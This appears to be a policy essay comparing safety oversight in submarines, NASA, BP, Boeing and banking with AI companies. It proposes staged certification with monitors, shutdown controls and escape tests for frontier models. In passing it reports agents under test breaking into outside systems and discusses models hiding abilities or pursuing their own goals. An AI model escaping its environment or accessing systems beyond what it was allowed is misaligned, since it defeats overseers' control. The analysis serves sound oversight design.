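Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in banking regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that government examiners at large banks can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases can close it. By contrast, she thinks outside evaluators will look much like an internal compliance department if AI companies choose them, control what they see and can ignore their conclusions.

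The comparison with banking is less exact on funding. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that some bank supervisors get their money from a levy on banks. This does not necessarily compromise a supervisor if the banks have to pay regardless of what the supervisor decides. A pooled fund would give AI supervisors part of this protection, but a company could still withdraw from a voluntary contract. The researchers accept that a contract is weakest when it is needed most, and they think lasting supervision will need a law.

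A supervisor with strong powers may also fail to use them. The Swiss regulator FINMA had broad authority over Credit Suisse and raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed in 2023. Hill adds that the cost of supervision falls hardest on smaller competitors and that, after a crisis, critics often accuse supervisors of being too close to the banks. Evaluators who share an office with AI researchers, and may hope to work for the company later, would face the same temptation to go easy on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms and a waiting period before a supervisor can work for the company.

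AI supervisors would also have a weaker basis for their decisions than bank supervisors. An examiner can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum. AI has no accepted equivalent, and Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A supervisor who stops a training run on weak evidence could waste a great deal of money and lose the staff's support, but waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late. A stop power would therefore need rules on what evidence justifies a stop, how long a stop lasts and how the company can appeal. The proposal leaves most of these rules for later.

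Banking offers a precedent for starting supervision without a law. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association through which banks settled payments, examined members when rumors spread about them. It published its findings and could suspend or expel a bank that failed the examination. Expulsion hurt because banks needed the clearing house to do business. An AI company that left a supervision agreement would lose nothing comparable unless its customers, insurers or suppliers of computing power insisted on supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues want them to do so.

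For now, the researchers ask companies only to publish who holds each power, who can override it and how long checking takes compared with building. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in the demand for those tools. Their argument about what evaluators lack does not depend on that interest, because anyone can check whether the pledges include a stop power.

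Governments have already shown that an outsider can stop a model. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that banned foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company briefly had to disable both. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that officials lifted the restrictions in late June, after weeks of talks in which Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners, then released it widely after receiving what it called a green light. Both interventions changed the companies' behavior, which no evaluator has the authority to require. But officials used trade law and private negotiation, so a company could not know in advance what would lead to a stop or how to end one.

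## What the cases share, where they differ and what carries over to AI

The organizations in the table divide safety authority very differently, but in nearly every case the checkers' money or careers depend on an organization that wants the work to go ahead.

| Case | Sets requirements | Checks | Signs | Can stop | Pays and appoints the checkers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | Technical authority | Shipyard, Navy overseers, safety office | Submarine executive | Any of three parties | The Navy, outside the new-construction programs | No certified submarine lost; decades of supplier fraud |
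| Naval Reactors | Director | Field and headquarters staff | Director | Director | Director | No reactor accident reported; exam cheating |
| NASA before 2003 | Shuttle program | Safety staff at the centers | Program and headquarters | Mainly program managers | Largely the programs | Two shuttles lost |
| NASA since 2006 | Engineers and safety staff at the centers | The same staff | Program, technical authority and safety office | Administrator, on appeal | Centers, with money from outside the program | One launch over two recorded objections, safely |
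| BP before late 2010 | Headquarters guidelines, applied locally | Site staff | Line managers | Line managers | Business units | 26 killed in two explosions |
| BP from late 2010 | Central function | Its experts at the sites | Not public | Central function, within defined rights | Central function, under the chief executive | Too little evidence to judge |
| Boeing 737 MAX | FAA | Boeing's delegates and the FAA | FAA | FAA | Boeing, for the delegates | 346 killed in two crashes |
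| Credit Suisse | The bank, under regulators' rules | Risk department | Business managers | Business and risk managers | The bank | $5.5 billion lost |
| OpenAI | Leadership | Testers and an advisory group | Chief executive or designate | Chief executive or board | Leadership | Agents under test broke into another company |
| Anthropic | Two executives propose, board approves | Mostly in-house experts | The same two executives | Apparently either one; sometimes the board or Trust | Mostly the company | Models under test entered outside systems |
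| Google DeepMind | The company | Mostly in-house teams | A council | The same council | The company | Public "experimental" release before safety documents |
| Microsoft | The company | Mostly in-house teams | AI governance executives | The same executives | The company | Earlier joint review board bypassed |
| Meta | The company | Mostly in-house teams | Senior decision-makers | The same people | The company | Plan to automate most product reviews |
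| White House accord | Each company | Internal team and outside auditor | Not specified | Not specified | Each company | Auditors due by December 31, 2026 |

The two Navy programs have the best safety records, but one has three parties who can each stop the work and the other has a single director. The number of parties with a veto therefore does not predict which organizations have accidents.

The failures differ in where the process broke down. Boeing's delegates and the engineers who worried about Columbia suspected a danger but could not stop the work. The FAA could have withheld the MAX's certificate, and OpenAI's leaders could have ended the tests on July 5, but they lacked information that others in their organizations had. Credit Suisse's risk department had the information and had limits to enforce, but it let the client exceed them.

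### Independent, involved, informed and informative

After the loss of Columbia, congressional staff checking NASA's reforms asked David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, how to design a safety organization. In *How to design a safety organization* (2012), Woods recalls answering that such an organization needs four properties.

A safety organization must be independent enough to challenge senior managers' assumptions about risk. It must be involved in everyday decisions, such as granting waivers, reviewing readiness and deciding what counts as an anomaly. It must be informed, actively finding out how people really do the work instead of relying on the official description. And it must be informative, using what it learns to show managers where to intervene.

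These properties conflict, because the separation that protects a reviewer's judgment also limits what the reviewer knows. A separate reviewer who starts attending the builders' design meetings learns more, but soon has a share in the decisions. Someone who helped choose a safety filter in March may find it hard to condemn it in June.

Woods warns that even with a voice in senior management, a safety group can be disconnected from operations, and that managers who feel threatened may keep it busy counting things that do not matter. NASA's headquarters safety office had this problem before the loss of Columbia.

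Woods calls a second trap "cold water and an empty gun". The safety group raises a question that halts production, which is the cold water. The managers then ask how to fix the problem within their budget and schedule, and the group has nothing to offer, which is the empty gun. After this happens a few times, managers stop inviting the group. Woods would therefore give the group its own money for fixes, such as training people to respond to anomalies. He also wants its funding to be independent and its leaders chosen outside the normal chain of command, because senior managers will periodically try to dominate it.

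Timing makes this harder because safety spending matters most when production pressure is highest, which is when managers feel least able to afford it. Safety groups also tend to act boldly just after an accident and lose influence as memories of it fade. A budget fixed several years ahead would help with both problems, but a promise of resources that managers can interpret later would not, as OpenAI's dispute over computing power for its Superalignment team suggests.

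Companies face a similar choice with specialists in human and organizational factors, who study how people's behavior and the design of an organization contribute to accidents. In *Human and Organisational Factors*, Journé, Laroche and colleagues describe two strategies. A visible specialist function can build expertise and argue for its concerns, but managers often ignore it except after a serious accident. Specialists who work quietly through ordinary activities can reach every level of the company, but their knowledge may become so diluted that nobody recognizes it as a separate concern.

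SUBSAFE eases the conflict by drawing most of its auditors from other SUBSAFE facilities. A welding supervisor from one yard knows what a bad weld record looks like and has no deadline to meet at the yard under audit. An AI company could similarly have engineers from one model team audit another team. Engineers from a rival company would be more independent, but companies would be reluctant to show a competitor how they train their models.

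Woods bases his account on accident investigations and research on decision-making. He did not compare organizations with the four properties to those without them, so his account explains failures better than it predicts them. He also draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities can manage shared fisheries and irrigation water through several overlapping authorities, with no single one in command. Woods thinks safety margins are the same kind of shared resource. The comparison supports dividing authority, but fishers who take too much eventually lose their own livelihoods, while a company that uses up its safety margin may mostly harm strangers.

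### When a second check helps

A second reviewer is useful only to the extent that the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two reviewers misses 20 percent of hazards. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same hazard 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they share a deadline, tools and assumptions, they may miss the same hazards, in which case the pair will still miss 20 percent.

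Most pairs probably fall in between. If *r* is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, the pair misses 4 + 16*r* percent of hazards, or 12 percent when the correlation is 0.5. A weaker second reviewer can then be the better choice. One who catches only half the hazards, but whose misses are independent of the first reviewer's, lowers the joint miss rate to 10 percent. Reviewers who specialize in different hazards can do better still, because each tends to catch what the other misses.

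Independent vetoes also hold up more sound releases. Suppose three parties can each stop a release, and each wrongly objects to 5 percent of sound ones. Between them, they will hold up about 14 percent of sound releases if their mistakes are independent, but only 5 percent if they always make the same mistakes. An organization that wants several independent vetoes therefore needs a quick way to resolve objections.

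Inspectors who work for a different employer can still make the same mistakes as the people they check. *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Standards* (Schaffer, 2015) describes a 1987 military specification that required commercial-grade pipe plus extra tests. Over the years, the commercial standard dropped some tests and made others optional, but the military specification still required them. The distributors thought they no longer had to do these tests. The Navy's own inspectors had no financial reason to approve the pipe, but they misread the change in the same way, accepted the pipe, and let it go into critical parts of submarines.

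In another of Schaffer's cases, a separate source of information led investigators to widespread falsification. During a decision on whether to accept a part, the distributor, Bristol Alloys, and the mill that had made the metal each supplied a copy of the same record, and the copies did not match. Inspecting the distributor's paperwork more carefully might never have exposed the falsification.

Shared errors matter especially for AI companies, which increasingly use one model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. If that pattern holds for safety work, a company that checks its newest model with another of its own models will get less protection than it would from the same number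 of independent checks, and the problem may grow as models improve.

Using a different type of checker may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models as graders and found that the two types tended to make the same errors. The cause is uncertain, and some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human graders whose answers were treated as correct.

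*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had two models judge pairs of opposite claims. Exactly one claim in each pair was true, so a model that accepted both had to be wrong about one. The study also used probes, which read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the answers, and harder to detect. All three studies used questions, claims or graded work rather than decisions about whether to release a model, so they suggest the direction of the problem more than its size.

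Giving reviewers a different task can make errors less alike. Leveson advises assessors to look for evidence that a design is unsafe rather than build an argument that it is safe. A developer's tester might confirm that a filter blocks a standard list of requests, while a second reviewer gets a week to try to defeat it by any means.

Outside reviewers should also share fewer of the company's pressures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes private auditors with deep, secure access to confidential information, so that developers no longer grade "their own homework". But if developers choose and pay these auditors, the two will still share a pressure, which would raise *r* in the illustration above. In *Three questions to ask before you trust an AI safety claim*, an auditor reports seeing this arrangement in every certification market they have worked in.

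### How far the submarine comparison goes

SUBSAFE is the most tempting model for AI companies, but submarines are easier to certify in several ways.

The Navy's requirements for submarines are fairly stable. Each new class builds on the specifications of earlier ones, and NASA found that Navy engineers relied heavily on the records of submarines already built and operated. AI developers have no such history, and they disagree about what their tests prove. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has judged the science too new for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

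A submarine also has a marked certification boundary, but nobody can locate the part of an AI model that holds its knowledge of pathogens and inspect only that part. Abilities that help one user debug software can help another attack it.

The Navy is the only customer for its submarines, so a builder cannot sell an uncertified one to someone else. An AI company has millions of potential customers, and its competitors may release first. If the company runs its own certification, it is also like a shipyard that certifies its own work.

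The most obvious difference is time. The Navy first certifies a submarine near the end of a five-year build, as Lloyd notes in *SUBSAFE* (2006). Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI releases occur roughly every 110 days. If five large developers each kept to that pace, together they would release a model about every three weeks. The last stage of SUBSAFE certification takes about three months, which is most of the interval between one company's releases at that pace.

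Finally, AI models change after release. Developers retrain them, connect them to new tools and adjust their filters, and users find new ways around the safeguards. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous when someone gives it access to a laboratory's ordering system.

Submarines change too, so the last difference is smaller than it looks. In 1969 the Navy considered letting USS Queenfish operate for an extra year before its overhaul. Lloyd reports that the inspection results were surprisingly poor, which showed that SUBSAFE's controls were not strong enough. The Navy responded by adding periodic inspections throughout a submarine's life. An AI certificate would similarly need tests repeated on a schedule and after every significant change.

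### What to certify against

A technical authority needs requirements, and skeptics can fairly ask where an AI company would get them. According to LawAI, supporters of private verifiers argue that rules fixed in advance cannot keep up with the technology. For example, a company might spend months agreeing on a test for one kind of cyberattack and then release a model that can carry out a different kind.

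The Navy's requirements were also unsettled at the start. Sullivan counted 37 changes in their first 11 years, or about one every 109 days, which is almost exactly the estimated interval between major AI releases. The Navy kept certifying submarines throughout. A requirement can therefore be useful before it is final, as long as everyone knows which version applies and who can change it.

The Navy took a similar approach to computer-controlled steering. NASA reports that a team of engineers and safety staff drew up ten rules for software that controlled critical functions. An overarching aim was that the software could never take control of the submarine from the crew. The rules came before the full requirements manual, which the Navy issued in 2004. Where nobody yet knows the right method, the Navy reviews and approves its contractor's recommended approach instead of prescribing one.

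This answers only part of the objection, because the Navy's changes all served one agreed purpose and engineers understood the physics of flooding. AI developers have not agreed on how much help with a pathogen is too much or how to recognize a model that is hiding its abilities. The Navy also learned from a wreck, but AI companies need to write their requirements before an equivalent disaster.

The choice of requirements matters at least as much as the checker's independence. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, cites the American drug Elixir Sulfanilamide. In 1937 the manufacturer's laboratory tested the drug's flavor, appearance and fragrance, and cleared it for sale. Nobody had tested whether it was poisonous, and it killed more than 100 people. An independent laboratory running the same three tests would also have cleared it.

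*Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator and the developer draw up a list of requirements while the model is training, along with experiments to show that the model meets each one. The paper lists writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments as two of the main obstacles. Both are much easier for a narrow certificate than for one declaring a model safe in general.

A company can check today whether a test environment has a route to the internet, whether a monitor detects a staged escape, and who can copy the model. It can also measure how often a filter blocks requests from a defined set. It cannot yet verify that a model will never pursue goals of its own. A technical authority could certify the results of these checks and measurements and state plainly that the certificate does not cover what goals the model might pursue. Managers or the public may still mistake this certificate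 for a general guarantee of safety.

### A new model under SUBSAFE-style rules

Suppose a company plans to train a model that may be very good at biology and cyberattacks. The delays in this example are rough guesses for a company that already has the staff and tools.

The certification boundary covers everything whose failure could let the model escape its permitted environment or give an outsider serious help with a weapon or an attack. It includes the stored model, the training and test environments, their network connections, any passwords given to agents, the monitoring software, the shutdown mechanism and the filters. The company lists each item and names its owner. The model's tone, price and skill at writing poetry are outside the boundary, so the product team can change them freely.

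Three parties share the authority. The program leader builds the model and answers for its cost and schedule. A technical authority writes the requirements and decides on waivers. A safety office audits the evidence. The board appoints the heads of the technical authority and the safety office and sets their budgets for several years. The executive above the program leader signs each certificate, but any of the three parties can hold up the signature. Only the full board can override an objection, and it must record its reasons.

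| Stage | Evidence needed | What stops the next step | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Signed records of attempts to reach the internet from inside the environment, and of staged escapes that the monitor caught | A missing record or a failed test | 1–2 weeks |
| Training | Tests of dangerous capabilities at set points, compared with the program leader's forecast | An escape, or a result far above the forecast | 0–2 weeks |
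| Internal use | Full capability tests, and an audit of selected results | An unresolved audit finding | 3–4 weeks |
| Release | Tests of the final model and filters, with all waivers and objections | An objection from any party | 2–3 weeks |
| After release | Repeated tests, on a schedule and after each change | A missed or failed test | None before release |

The process has to start before training because a model can do harm before anyone considers releasing it, as OpenAI's July 2026 incident showed. *Certified Safe* also calls for authorization before training and lists unapproved internal use among the main enforcement problems.

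If an agent escapes during training, the run stops automatically. The program leader can restart it only after someone has repaired the environment, a different person has tested the repair, and both have signed the record. This procedure is the equivalent of SUBSAFE's re-entry control. Most stops might last a day or two, but a stop could last much longer if the escape revealed a basic flaw.

Internal use replaces sea trials and proceeds in small steps. A few employees first use the model without network access, then a larger group uses it with limited tools. Meanwhile, the safety office traces several important test results to their origins. According to NASA, Navy auditors doing this kind of audit ask who installed a part, who inspected it, what qualifications they had and where the test data is. The AI auditors would ask which version of the model the testers used, who ran the test, where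 the raw transcripts are and who could have changed the scoring.

At the release stage, the filter stops only 97 percent of requests for help with pathogens, short of the required 99 percent. A small test could miss this shortfall. The filter would pass about one time in five if the test used 100 requests and allowed at most one failure, but almost never if it used 1,000 requests and allowed at most ten. The technical authority therefore has to specify the test as well as the target. Even a large test can mislead if real attackers ask in ways the testers did not try.

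The program leader asks for a waiver. The technical authority can refuse, or grant it with conditions. The Navy grants conditional waivers for submarines in service, sometimes limiting their depth or speed until a fault is fixed. Here the technical authority might allow the release on the condition that the model answers advanced biology questions only for vetted laboratories until the filter reaches 99 percent. Most customers would get the model on time.

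The guesses add up to six to eleven weeks, or about 40 to 70 percent of a 110-day release cycle. Later models should take less time because the company can reuse an approved environment and start training the next model while reviewers finish with the current one. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training by at least six weeks suggests that a large developer can bear a delay at the lower end of this range at least once. Delaying every model would be harder if rivals did not also delay theirs.

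Deadlines for reviewers could limit the delay, but their effect on companies depends on what happens when a deadline passes. *Certified Safe* notes that the 1938 American drug law gave regulators only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. If a release goes ahead when time runs out, the company gains by handing over its evidence late. Keeping the release on hold, as happens to a submarine without its certificate, gives the company a reason to prepare the evidence early.

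### The same model with embedded staff only

Now suppose the company has no technical authority or safety office. Its safety specialists work in the model team, and the program leader decides their pay and assignments.

Some things would go better with safety specialists embedded among the engineers. A specialist might notice in the second week that the training data includes detailed laboratory protocols, and get them removed that afternoon. A separate office might discover the resulting capability only months later, when fixing it would mean retraining the model. The specialists would also know which test results the engineers privately distrust. The added delay might be a few days.

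The specialists could run the same tests of the environment before training, but a missing record would delay the run only if the program leader chose to wait. If an agent escaped, the specialists would probably hear about it sooner than a central office would. The program leader, whose schedule depends on the run, would then decide whether to continue.

The difference would be clearest with the filter. The specialists would report that it stops 97 percent of requests, two points short of the requirement, and the program leader would weigh that shortfall against the launch date. The leader might delay the release, and a conscientious one often would. But the leader could also, without anyone else's signature, lower the requirement to 97 percent, promise to improve the filter later and release the model to everyone the same day.
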